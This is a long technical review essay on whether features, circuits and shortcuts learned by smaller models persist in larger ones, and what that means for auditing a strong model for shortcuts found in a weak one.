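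In the most detailed test, a model has to continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the 160-million-parameter model, attention heads (components that carry information from one word to another) do this in three steps. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others use this to steer attention away from "John". A third group copies "Mary" to the output, while related heads make the repeated name less likely.

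Tigges and colleagues then checked whether larger models rely on the same steps. For each step, they disabled the relevant heads and divided the effect on the answer by the effect of disabling every head that could have contributed at that point. In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the relevant heads generally accounted for more than 50 per cent of the total effect, and for more than 70 per cent at the last step. This is good evidence that the steps persist, because the test measures what the models use and not only what they encode.

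The algorithm persisted, but the heads that carried out its steps changed. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, but the model could still do the task. To detect repeated names, the larger models also used a type of head that the smaller model's circuit lacked.

Larger models also used more components for the same tasks, and correlations between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9. The extra components might refine the algorithm or serve as backups. Each circuit only had to reproduce 80 per cent of the model's performance, so a larger model could have an additional method that the analysis missed.

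The choice of tasks favours persistence. Tigges and colleagues picked tasks that small models can do, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and larger models did little better on them. They acknowledge that tasks small models can't do may allow a wider range of algorithms and show a different trend. All the Pythia models also learned from the same data, so the result supports conditional universality but does not test the strong form.

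### Mapping a small model's features into a larger one

If a large model keeps a small model's features as directions, a simple map might translate one set of directions into the other. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted such maps between pairs of models from the same family. For the activations *h*_A of a small model and *h*_B of a large one on the same text, they look for a matrix *P* and a vector *b* such that

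*h*_B ≈ *h*_A *P* + *b*.

This is an affine map, a linear map plus a constant shift. Chen and colleagues fit it by minimising the average squared difference between the two sides. At the same time, they fit a second map from the large model to the small one, with a penalty that pushes each map to undo the other. To translate a feature's direction *v*, they compute *vP*. Both maps are trained to reproduce the receiving model's activations, unlike the stitching maps that Smith and colleagues criticised, which are trained to get the right answer.

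To measure how much the map loses, they used it to stitch the first part of one model to the last part of the other. The table shows how badly each model or combination predicts the next piece of text (lower is better):

| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
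| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The scores are average log losses, so a loss of *L* corresponds to choosing among e^*L* equally likely options. Gemma 9B alone has a loss equivalent to about 11 options, and the combination that starts with Gemma 2B has one equivalent to about 27. Guessing blindly among 50,000 options would give a loss of 10.8. The map therefore transfers most of the information the receiving model needs to predict text, but no combination in the table predicts text better than the smaller model alone.

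Some loss is unavoidable when mapping a smaller model's activations to a larger model's. GPT-2 small has 768 activations per layer and GPT-2 medium has 1,024, so a linear map from the first can reach at most 768 of the 1,024 dimensions and loses anything the larger model encodes only in the others. Chen and colleagues also translated whole sparse autoencoders. In the Gemma pair, translation raised the share of variance left unexplained from 0.21 to 0.42. In the Pythia pair, however, training a good autoencoder for the larger model took 30 to 50 per cent less computation when it started from a translated one than when it started from scratch.

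How well a feature transferred to the larger model depended on its type. Chen and colleagues used a language model to rewrite sentences so that the structure stayed the same but the content changed, for instance by turning a list of fruit into a list of animals. They called a GPT-2 feature structural if it stayed active across the rewrites, and semantic otherwise. Structural features, such as one for the last comma in a list, mostly kept a similar effect on the larger model's predictions. Some semantic features transferred very well and others hardly at all. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use much of their extra capacity for more specific meanings, which would be refinement. But a poor transfer score could also mean that the larger model has replaced the feature, or that the map between the models is inaccurate.

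A feature can persist in a stronger model and still change its role. One structural feature in GPT-2 small switches off a particular attention head. After translation into GPT-2 medium, it still switched off a head but also switched on another, and the researchers could not explain why.

### Steering large models with vectors from small ones

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. To make Gemma answer in another language, Chen and colleagues took the average difference between its activations on text in that language and on English text. Vectors from the 2-billion-parameter model, translated by the map, often made the 9-billion-parameter model answer in the chosen language without being asked. They worked poorly for some languages and tended to work better for more common ones. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred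 less well.

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, give an account of why such transfer should work. They suppose that there is one universal set of features and that each model holds a compressed copy of it. If *u* is the full description of an input, the small model's activations are *h*_S = *Cu* and the large model's are *h*_T = *Du*, leaving out constants. The map from small to large decompresses the first and recompresses it for the second:

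*h*_T ≈ *D C*⁺ *h*_S,

where *C*⁺ is the pseudoinverse, the closest thing to an inverse that a compressing matrix has. Bello and colleagues report that maps of this kind preserved the effects of steering vectors. In one example, a vector from Gemma 2B made Gemma 9B continue an unrelated sentence with a story about dogs.

The equation is exact only if the small model represents everything the large model represents. If the small model merges two breeds of cow and the large one separates them, *C*⁺ can't recover the difference. The hypothesis is also explicitly limited to models with the same training data and tokenizer.

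To support universal features, Bello and colleagues fitted a linear map between the dictionaries of the two Gemma models and found a smaller error than for random matrices. This test requires the two dictionaries to list corresponding features in the same order, but that order is arbitrary. The steering results seem to be better evidence.

Other researchers report similar transfers. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits the map to the vectors that models use to turn their final activations into words, and steers the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with vectors from models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, find that vectors from smaller models can steer larger ones across a range of concepts. Their baseline is the model without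 steering, so the results show that the transferred vectors have an effect, but not how much of it was lost in the transfer.

Successful steering shows that the large model has a direction that produces the behaviour when researchers add it, but not that the model normally uses that direction. A large classifier might call a camel a cow when researchers add a strong grass signal, even if ordinary amounts of grass don't affect its answer. Steering therefore mostly rules out complete replacement. To rule out disuse, researchers would also have to remove the translated direction and see whether the model's ordinary behaviour changed.

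Transfer between families is less reliable. Cárdenas Piepereit converted activations from one model and inserted them into another, but found an effect in only one pair of models. In that pair, the inserted activations changed Phi-3-mini's output in the intended way in only 23 per cent of 30 trials. Both of his attempts with Mistral-7B, the largest model he used, failed in every trial.

### Similarity from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters

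In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared a wider range of language models: 14 with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and two with 70 and 72 billion. They gave the models 800 problems covering mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. If representations converge because models get better at capturing reality, we might expect the representations to be most alike on problems the models can solve.

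Usama and Chang found the opposite overall. Average CKA was higher on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved (0.897) than on problems that at least ten solved (0.830). They found the same pattern in neighbour overlap (0.645 and 0.584), and the gap in CKA was about as large when they included the two largest models. Usama and Chang suggest that models spread their attention more evenly over a problem they can't solve, which reduces the differences between the models. Their evidence is a correlation, and they did not test the explanation by changing the models' attention.

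The gap varied widely between domains. It was large for science (0.110) and misconceptions (0.084), negligible for common sense (0.007) and reversed for mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang think mathematics differs because arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. If it is right, a strong model should share more of a weak model's methods in domains with few good solutions.

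It is unclear how well the study sorted problems by difficulty. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 51 per cent of the problems, while the 1.5-billion-parameter one solved 55 per cent. This suggests that the scores may partly reflect whether a model gave its answer in the expected format, and it means that size is a poor guide to strength among these models. Because Usama and Chang averaged over all pairs of models, their results don't show whether a weak and a strong model are less alike than two equally strong ones.

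Usama and Chang also compared the 14 trained models with copies that had random weights. The untrained copies were more alike, with an average CKA of 0.864 compared with 0.612 for the trained models. They conclude that much of the similarity comes from the architecture and that training makes models less alike. Neighbour overlap was also higher without training (0.592 compared with 0.435). CKA alone would be weak evidence because it can be high by chance, but chance would give a neighbour overlap of less than 0.01.

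By contrast, training raised neighbour overlap in Cárdenas Piepereit's comparison. The inputs may explain the difference. He used mostly single words, and a network with random weights would place "doctor" near "hospital" only by chance. Usama and Chang used whole problems, many of which share words and formatting, so even two random networks can place the same problems close together. If so, the untrained score measures overlap in wording. Training could reduce this similarity while adding shared abstractions, and a single average cannot separate the two effects.

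### Where in a model similarity lies

Usama and Chang next divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. CKA averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They infer that findings about how models read their input should carry over to other models, while findings about later reasoning probably will not.

This may be too pessimistic about the later layers. Late layers prepare a choice among output tokens, and models from different developers use different sets of tokens, so their late activations could differ even if their reasoning were the same. The paper also reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. The name-copying heads that Tigges and colleagues studied carry out the final step of their task, and they still recurred across model sizes, although within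 one model family.

The same study contains a rare test for disuse. A probe trained on one model to predict whether its answer would be correct was right 66 per cent of the time on other models. Usama and Chang then removed the directions that carried this information, which changed only 1.5 per cent of answers, or 5.5 per cent in a larger test. They conclude that models share this information but don't use it much. The evidence for sharing is modest, because always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9 per cent of the time. Removal may also have had little effect because the probe found few of the relevant directions. Still, combining a probe with removal is the right way to distinguish persistence from disuse, and researchers could apply it to a feature like grass.

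### Equal behaviour with different internals

Two models can behave identically and still have different representations. In a network with two linear layers, the output is *W*₂*W*₁*x*. Multiplying the first layer by any invertible matrix *G* and the second by its inverse changes the hidden activations but not the output:

(*W*₂*G*⁻¹)(*GW*₁)*x* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*.

If *G* stretches the grass direction tenfold, grass dominates the distances between photographs, but every label stays the same. Usama and Chang cite a proof by Braun, Grant and Saxe that similarity of function and similarity of representation need not go together in deep linear networks. An affine map would recover the correspondence, at least in this example, because *G* is linear.

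*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) disputes "representational optimism", the usually unstated belief that representations improve as models get larger. It proposes the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, which holds that a network can perform well while its internal representation is badly organised. For example, a classifier might have separate cow detectors for pastures and barns, with no common concept of a cow, and the pasture detector might be mixed up with features for fences.

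*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) explains why ordinary tests would miss this. Two representations can agree on every input from the usual distribution and still respond differently when someone intervenes on one of the causes. A network with two cow detectors might label every photograph in the collection correctly, but changing one detector would affect only half the cows.

This hypothesis conflicts with the rising part of Olah's curve, where capable models have cleaner concepts because they have the capacity for them. If training stops improving a representation once the outputs are right, a stronger model's representations could be disordered in the same way as a weaker model's, or in a different way. Kumar and colleagues draw on observations first made in artificial life and in neuroevolution, where researchers evolve networks instead of training them in the usual way. How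 far those observations apply to large language models is an open question. But the hypothesis is a reason not to infer from a strong model's good performance that its abstractions match those of people or of a weaker model.

### Small training runs as predictors of large ones

Developers routinely train small models to choose data for large ones, assuming that data affect both in the same way. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested this assumption in *Small-to-Large Generalization* by training language models with 40 to 760 million parameters on ten training distributions. For each size, they measured how the choice of training data changed the loss on six test sets.

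The losses of small and large models generally rose and fell together. This held for models with 57 million parameters, which took 175 times less computation to train than the largest model. It held even on some tests where the small models answered no better than chance, because small changes in probability can affect the loss before they affect the answers. For models with 40 million parameters, trained with 370 times less computation, the correlation was still high on four test sets but weaker on the question-answering sets SQuAD and TriviaQA. Agreement was also much less consistent on individual SQuAD questions than on individual common-sense items from HellaSwag.

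The losses of a small and a large model can be correlated even if the models don't share abstractions. A small model might benefit from Wikipedia because it learns the names of towns, and a large one because it learns how the towns are related. In a second experiment, Khaddaj and colleagues came closer to measuring the features themselves by estimating which training pictures most helped or hurt an image classifier's prediction on a given test picture. For ImageNet, estimates from networks 1,000 times smaller predicted the largest network's behaviour almost as well as estimates from the largest network itself (a correlation of 0.19, compared with 0.21).

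The training pictures that most helped the small and large networks also largely overlapped and often looked alike. If photographs of cows on grass help both networks with the same test picture, the two may well have learned something similar. But correlations of about 0.2 are low in absolute terms, partly because of randomness in training and limits of the method, so most of what determines the large network's predictions remains unexplained.

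Small training runs can also mislead for reasons unrelated to model size. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 ways of preparing training text. When a 125-million-parameter model was trained with a standard learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), its ranking of the datasets often differed from that of a 1-billion-parameter model tuned separately for each dataset. Even within the small model, a slight change in the learning rate reversed the ranking of two versions of a dataset.

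Their remedy is to train the small model with a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual, which raised the rank correlation between the two models above 0.95. A simplified calculation shows why. After one step with learning rate *η*, the change in test loss is approximately

−*η* (*g*_test · *g*_train) + (*η*²/2) *g*_trainᵀ *H* *g*_train,

where each *g* is the direction in which the corresponding loss rises fastest and *H* describes the curvature of the test loss. When *η* is tiny, the second term hardly matters, and the ranking depends on whether the training text pushes the weights in a direction that also helps on the test text.

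This result is useful for choosing data, but it is weaker evidence about abstractions because agreement improves when the small model is trained so that it measures how well the two sets of text match. The small model can then rank datasets correctly without having learned the features that the large model will learn from them. The failures at ordinary learning rates also show that a difference between a weak and a strong model may come from how developers tuned them, even when both learned from the same data.

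### The largest gap anyone has tested

These experiments cover very different ranges of size:

| Study | Evidence | Smallest and largest model | Ratio of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Mapping and steering | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | about 4 |
| *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* | Steering | Llama 3 1B and 8B | 8 |
| Tigges and colleagues | Algorithm for choosing a name | Pythia 160M and 2.8B | about 18 |
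| Khaddaj and colleagues | Effect of data on language models' losses | 40M and 760M | 19 |
| Usama and Chang | Similarity scores | Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 72B | 48 |

The largest model in Usama and Chang's study is 48 times the size of the smallest (72 divided by 1.5), which is less than two orders of magnitude, though they describe the range as three. They also report no score for that pair. The evidence about specific features and algorithms comes from narrower ranges of model size, and the evidence that features still work when translated between models comes from some of the narrowest.

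The two largest models in these comparisons, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, date from 2024 and solved about 80 per cent of Usama and Chang's problems. The leading models of October 2026 are several generations newer. Their developers do not generally publish parameter counts, so the gap in size is unknown, but the gap in capability is clearly large. Usama and Chang warn that the pattern they found may change above 400 billion parameters. None of the comparisons reaches the part of Olah's curve where abstractions are supposed to become alien.

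Even if most features persist from each model to the next, many may not persist from the weakest model to the strongest, because small losses add up. If 90 per cent of features persisted at each step and losses were independent, only 59 per cent would remain after five steps. Trends also do not always continue. Agreement between language and vision models rose with capability in older language models but levelled off in newer ones. And successive generations differ in training data as well as size, whereas the best evidence for persistence comes from model families trained on the same data.

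## Auditing a strong model for shortcuts found in a weak one

Suppose the engineer's small classifier turned out to identify cows by the grass around them. A zoo wants to use a much larger classifier from another company and asks an auditor to check it first. The auditor already has a list of the small classifier's shortcuts, and testing for those takes far less work than starting from nothing. Testing a model for reliance on listed shortcuts is called a *shortcut audit*. How much the audit can establish depends partly on how many of the weak model's abstractions the strong model shares.

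### The audit step by step

1. *Find candidates.* The auditor takes shortcuts from an earlier audit, or trains a small model on the same task and looks for the cues it relies on. Suppose one of them is grass. This step assumes that grass also went with cows in the strong model's training data, and that the strong model has a feature for it.
2. *Break the correlation.* She cuts cows out of their photographs and pastes one copy of each onto new grass and another onto sand. This assumes that the strong model responds to the same version of the cue. If it relies only on mown pasture, a test that uses reeds as the grass will find nothing.
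3. *Measure the loss.* She subtracts the strong model's accuracy on sand from its accuracy on grass. Pasting makes both sets of pictures look odd, but that effect should cancel as long as the sets differ only in the ground.
4. *Decide.* A loss of 15 points would cost the zoo 6 points of accuracy on cows if 40 per cent of its cows stand on sand, and nothing if they all stand on grass. This step assumes that she knows the conditions of use and that her list contains every shortcut that matters.

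Only the third step measures the strong model directly. A drop in the strong model's accuracy on sand counts against it whether or not its representation resembles the weak model's.

### Why weak models reveal shortcuts

A shortcut is often easy to extract and right most of the time, so a model with little capacity may learn little else. The model then makes confident mistakes wherever the shortcut gives the wrong answer. If the engineer's classifier had learned to use only the ground, every photograph it misclassified would show a cow on sand or a camel on grass, and anyone who looked through them would soon see the pattern.

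Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Learning from Others' Mistakes* with language models that are tiny by today's standards. Their weak learner, TinyBERT, had 4 million parameters, and their main model, BERT-base, had 110 million. Both learned from the same examples from MNLI, a collection of 433,000 sentence pairs. For each pair, the model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

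The researchers hand-sorted 1,000 training examples that TinyBERT had got wrong with high confidence. In 43 per cent of them, it had predicted a contradiction and the second sentence contained a negative word such as "not" or "never". In another 43 per cent, it had predicted that the second sentence followed from the first, and the two sentences shared at least five words. Earlier researchers had reported both biases.

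An auditor has a harder task than Sanh and colleagues, who knew which biases to look for. They also noticed that words such as "dull" and "boring" often led TinyBERT to predict a contradiction, but they did not pursue this. Their experiment is good evidence that a weak model's errors reflect known shortcuts, but weaker evidence that an auditor without a list of biases would recognise new ones.

It also shows that the larger model shared one of the shortcuts. HANS is a test set of sentence pairs that share most of their words. The second sentence follows from the first in half of the pairs but not in the other half, which includes pairs like "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge".

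| Model | Accuracy on MNLI | HANS, second sentence follows | HANS, it does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | 66.9% | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% |
| BERT-base, trained against TinyBERT | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% |

TinyBERT classified nearly every HANS pair by its shared words. BERT-base did so less often, but its accuracy of 26.7 per cent was well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The strength of the shortcut also varied between six training runs of BERT-base, with a standard deviation of 6 points, so the findings from an audit of one run may not hold for another.

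For the last row, Sanh and colleagues added TinyBERT's scores to the main model's scores during training. With two possible answers, if *w* and *m* are the weak and main models' scores for the right answer, the push that an example gives the main model is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(*m* + *w*)).

At *m* = 0, the push is 0.98 if the weak model is confidently wrong (*w* = −4) and 0.02 if it is confidently right (*w* = 4). The main model therefore learns mostly from examples where the shortcut fails.

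This works only if the weak model is weak enough. When the weak model had 41 million parameters, the main model got 97 per cent of the HANS pairs right when the second sentence did not follow from the first, but only 3 per cent when it did. It had apparently learned to do the opposite of the shortcut, and its accuracy on MNLI fell to 28 per cent.

### When the strong model uses other evidence

Training against a weak model assumes that the strong model would use the same shortcut on the same examples. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested this assumption on MNLI and on FEVER, a collection of claims to check against evidence. For examples that both the weak model and BERT-base got right, they deleted one word at a time and recorded how much each model's score for the right answer fell. If the pattern of drops across words differed enough between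 the two models, they concluded that the models had used different evidence. Two people had also judged 1,000 examples, and the automatic comparison agreed well with their judgments.

On MNLI, TinyBERT and BERT-base were both right on 62 per cent of the examples, and in about a third of these they relied on different words in the input. On FEVER, they did so in close to half of the examples that both got right. In one example, the weak model, which may have read only one of the two sentences, predicted a contradiction mostly because of the word "never". BERT-base also used "worked" in the first sentence and "never worked" in the second.

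Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that training methods which discount every example a weak model gets right waste useful data. For an auditor, this means that a shortcut found in a weak model is only a candidate until she has tested the strong model. The weak model is still a useful guide, since the two models used similar words in most of these examples. Amirkhani and Pilehvar also point out that when the strong model uses different evidence, that evidence could be another shortcut. In that case, the weak model would have led the auditor to an example where the strong model uses a shortcut, but not to the cue it relies on.

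### A watermark that carried over

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) reported a shortcut in ImageNet that appeared in nearly every vision model tested. Many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters naming a carton factory or its contact person, but none of the carton pictures in the validation set has one. The researchers added a similar watermark to every validation picture and measured how accuracy changed, both overall and for cartons. Their watermark was worded differently from the originals, but models still responded to it.

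| Model | Training pictures | Ordinary accuracy | Overall change | Change for cartons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 |
| Vision transformer, large | ImageNet | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 |
| MAE, huge | ImageNet | 86.9% | −3.5 | +30 |
| CLIP, large | OpenAI's web collection | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 |
| CLIP, huge | LAION-2B | 77.9% | −3.6 | +16 |
| SWAG, huge | Instagram, then ImageNet | 88.5% | −3.1 | +18 |

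Larger models lost much less accuracy overall, but this may be because they cope better with a watermark covering part of the picture, not because they had nearly outgrown the shortcut. The carton column is more informative because a model has little reason to recognise cartons better with a watermark on top unless it has learned the association. For models trained only on ImageNet, the gain in carton accuracy hardly shrank with size. It was smaller for models trained on other pictures, though these also differed in their training methods. The carton figures are rough because ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per category, so a 12-point change is only six pictures.

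CLIP has the shortcut even though it was not trained on ImageNet. Li and colleagues also found watermarks in carton pictures from LAION, one of the collections used to train CLIP models. The shortcut seems to have persisted because the correlation exists across the web, as conditional universality would predict. An auditor who knew only that the two models had different training sets might have wrongly concluded that CLIP lacked the shortcut.

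### Several shortcuts at once

Li and colleagues also built a dataset called UrbanCars to study how shortcuts interact. A model has to tell city cars, such as saloons, from country cars, such as trucks. The background matches the type of car in 95 per cent of the training pictures, and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, matches it equally often. The two cues are independent given the type of car, so both fail to match it in only 0.25 per cent of the pictures.

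A ResNet-50 scored 97.6 per cent on pictures with the usual mixture. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background was misleading, by 11.2 points when only the object was, and by 69.2 points when both were. An auditor who tested one cue at a time would have seriously underestimated the problem. However, the number of combinations to test grows quickly, and a list of ten shortcuts already has 45 pairs.

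The network also learned the two shortcuts at different times. After one pass through the training data, its answers matched the background in 83 per cent of balanced test pictures and the object in 61 per cent. After a second pass, both figures were about 71 per cent. The shortcut an auditor finds in a briefly trained weak model may therefore depend on when she stopped training it.

More training data did not weaken every shortcut. When objects appeared as drawings or sculptures, a model trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures lost 20 points of accuracy, while an ImageNet model of the same architecture lost 50. But misleading backgrounds lowered the Instagram model's accuracy by 10.4 points, compared with 5.4 for the ImageNet model, so the weak model's background shortcut was worse in the strong one.

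### Shortcuts shared by vision-language models

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested 15 models that answer questions about pictures on a much longer list of shortcuts. They started with 11,225 questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to a misleading cue, and human reviewers accepted 194 of its explanations. For example, a model might say the weather is rainy because someone is holding an umbrella, although the sun is visibly shining.

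To check each explanation, the researchers generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without it, keeping the correct answer the same. They kept the 124 shortcuts where the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 points in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max.

The fairest test of transfer comes from the 12 models that were not used to choose the cases. They answered 23 to 51 per cent of questions correctly on the generated pictures with misleading cues, compared with 64 to 85 per cent of ordinary questions. Guessing would give about 41 per cent. Part of the gap may have other causes, because the ordinary questions were different and used real photographs. But every model's accuracy fell by at least 30 points, which suggests that many of the shortcuts carried over between models from different developers.

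A larger model was not always better at resisting them:

| Model | Misleading cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 38.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 42.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.4% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o | 47.0% | 82.7% |

The 90-billion-parameter Llama did better than the smaller Llama on ordinary questions but worse on misleading ones. In the GPT-4o pair, the stronger model was much better on both. Because these results concern transfer between models of roughly similar generations, and the list came from GPT-4o, one of the stronger models in the group, they do not show how many of a weak model's shortcuts would reappear in a much stronger one.

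### When a weak model labels the data

A strong model can also pick up a weak model's shortcuts by learning from its answers. In weak-to-strong training, a weak *teacher* learns from labelled examples and then labels a larger set for a strong *student*. Researchers use this setup to study how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) examines when the student outperforms its teacher if both sets contain a shortcut.

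Call an animal on unusual ground, such as a cow on sand, a rare case. Let *ℓ* be the share of rare cases in the teacher's labelled data, *u* their share in the student's unlabelled data, and *t* their share in the test. In the simplest version of the theory, the student has plenty of data and encodes backgrounds in a completely different way from the teacher. Its advantage over the teacher is then proportional to

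*d* + *g* [(*t* − *ℓ*)² − (*u* − *ℓ*)²],

where *d* is the number of dimensions the teacher uses for the background and *g* measures how far apart the teacher places usual and unusual backgrounds. The first squared term is the teacher's own loss from the shortcut. The second is the loss the student suffers because its data differ from the teacher's.

Suppose rare cases make up 40 per cent of the teacher's examples, 10 per cent of the student's and 50 per cent of the test. The term in square brackets is then 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08. If *d* = 1, the student does worse than its teacher once *g* exceeds 12.5. If the student's data had the same share of rare cases as the teacher's, the student would always do better than the teacher.

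Liu and colleagues tested the theory with five pretrained vision models, combined into up to ten teacher-student pairs, on four sets of pictures with misleading cues. When the teacher had learned from skewed data, students outperformed their teachers most reliably when the students' pictures had the same skew. Their advantage shrank as those pictures became more balanced. This is surprising because balancing the data normally weakens a shortcut. One likely reason is that such a teacher mislabels many rare cases, so a balanced set contains more of its mistakes. When the teacher had learned from balanced data, adding rare cases to the student's pictures helped.

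An auditor who inspects only the pictures in the strong model's training set could therefore miss a shortcut that entered through the labels. She also needs to know whether another model produced those labels and, if so, what that model was trained on. But the study measures the student's advantage in accuracy, so it does not show which shortcuts passed from teacher to student. The theory also assumes that the strong model partly separates the animal from the background, which is what she wants to find out.

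### Prompts that carry over poorly

Some of a model's quirks may be specific to that model. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts that improve a model's answers despite being unrelated to the task. These prompts set a tone, a persona or a ritual without mentioning the subject. The researchers found such prompts for OLMo-3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and tried them on two smaller models. They report that the prompts generally transferred poorly, both between models and between tasks.

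The claim about models depends on the comparison. OLMo scored 89.7 per cent on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems, while the small models scored 37 to 38 per cent with the same prompt. But they are weaker models and would score lower with any prompt. It is fairer to compare the transferred prompt with one found for the small model itself:

| Task | Model | OLMo's prompt | Own prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
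| GSM8K | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 37.8% | 53.2% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B | 36.5% | 38.7% |
| MATH500 | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 23.7% | 24.7% |
| MATH500 | Llama-3.2-1B | 15.3% | 20.7% |
| MedQA | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 38.0% | 40.2% |
| MedQA | Llama-3.2-1B | 38.4% | 40.4% |

Most of these losses are between 1 and 5 points, but a small loss does not prove that the prompt's effect transferred. On GSM8K and MedQA, the small models did about as well with an ordinary instruction to reason step by step as with their own spurious prompts, so there may have been little effect to transfer.

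Transfer between tasks was clearly worse. With a prompt found for medical questions, OLMo's score on GSM8K fell to 14.2 per cent. The experiment has limited bearing on audits, because the prompts went from a stronger model to weaker ones, and sensitivity to odd instructions differs from reliance on a cue that predicts the label in training data. It is still a reason to retest a known weakness whenever the model or the task changes.

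### Counting what an audit misses

Suppose a weak model has ten known shortcuts, and a strong model uses 15, including eight of those ten. If the tests are perfect, testing the strong model for all ten will confirm eight, rule out two and miss the seven that only the strong model uses. So 80 per cent of the list applies to the strong model, but the list covers only 53 per cent of the strong model's shortcuts.

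The weak model may have been unable to detect the seven missing shortcuts. For example, if most of the camel photographs came from one make of camera, a large network might learn to recognise the faint noise the camera's sensor leaves in every picture, while a small network would not.

Suppose the company retrains the strong model with extra photographs from a picture agency. These show cows on roads and beaches, which breaks three of the eight shared shortcuts, but they also introduce four new ones, such as the agency's logo on most of the camel pictures. Suppose instead that the company keeps the original photographs and adds captions. The captions contain the same associations as the photographs, so all eight shared shortcuts remain, and the model learns six more from the wording.

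| Strong model | Shortcuts it uses | Found | Listed but not used | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| With new photographs | 16 | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| With captions | 21 | 8 | 2 | 13 |

The auditor sees only the third and fourth columns. With the new photographs, her tests find fewer shortcuts, so the model seems to have improved even though it uses one more than before. With captions, her results do not change, but she misses nearly twice as many shortcuts.

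She could use a second list to estimate roughly how many shortcuts she has missed. If two independent searches each find eight of the strong model's shortcuts, and four are on both lists, the estimated total is 8 × 8/4 = 16. But two weak models will probably lead her to the same easy shortcuts, which would make the estimate too low. If seven were on both lists, the estimate would be 8 × 8/7, or about nine, even if the true number were 15.

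### Positive findings and clean results

If the strong model is much less accurate on cows pasted onto sand than on the same cows pasted onto grass, it relies on something that differs between the two sets. This conclusion doesn't depend on any theory of universality. The test alone doesn't identify the cue, though. Sand is usually brighter than grass, so the model might be responding to brightness, and the auditor would have to test dark sand and bright grass to find out. The result also doesn't show that the strong model has the weak model's feature, because two models can make the same mistake for different reasons.

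If the audit finds no shortcut, the auditor can conclude only that the model lost no detectable accuracy on the versions of the cue she tested. The size of the loss she can detect depends on the number of pictures. Suppose the true accuracies are 95 per cent on grass and 90 per cent on sand. With 50 separate pictures in each set, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, as large as the loss. With 1,000 in each set, it is about 1.2 points. Even a precise result for each cue does not show whether the model fails when two cues mislead it together, as in UrbanCars.

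She could conclude from ten clean tests that the model has no shortcuts only if she assumed that it uses none missing from her list. Even strong universality would not justify this assumption, because two models could learn the same features and still base their decisions on different ones. The strong model might therefore rely on a cue that the weak model encodes but ignores.

### Repairing the audit

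The most direct improvement is to search for shortcuts in the audited model itself, starting from its own errors. This can take a lot of work. When Yang and colleagues did it for GPT-4o, human reviewers rejected 89 per cent of the explanations that the model proposed for its errors, and about a third of those they accepted failed later checks. The method also needs questions with known answers, and it finds only shortcuts that cause errors on those questions. If every cow in a benchmark is on grass, a model that relies on grass to recognise cows will make no errors for the auditor to examine.

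Inspecting the training data can reveal such a shortcut before it causes an error. The auditor can count how often each label occurs with grass, sand or a watermark, and compare this with how often they occur together where the model will be used. This requires access to the data, which developers often withhold. Yang and colleagues consider it impractical to label every possible cue in a collection drawn from the whole web, so the auditor would have to work with samples and guess which cues to count. Any correlation she found would only be a candidate shortcut, because a model may not use every cue that predicts the label.

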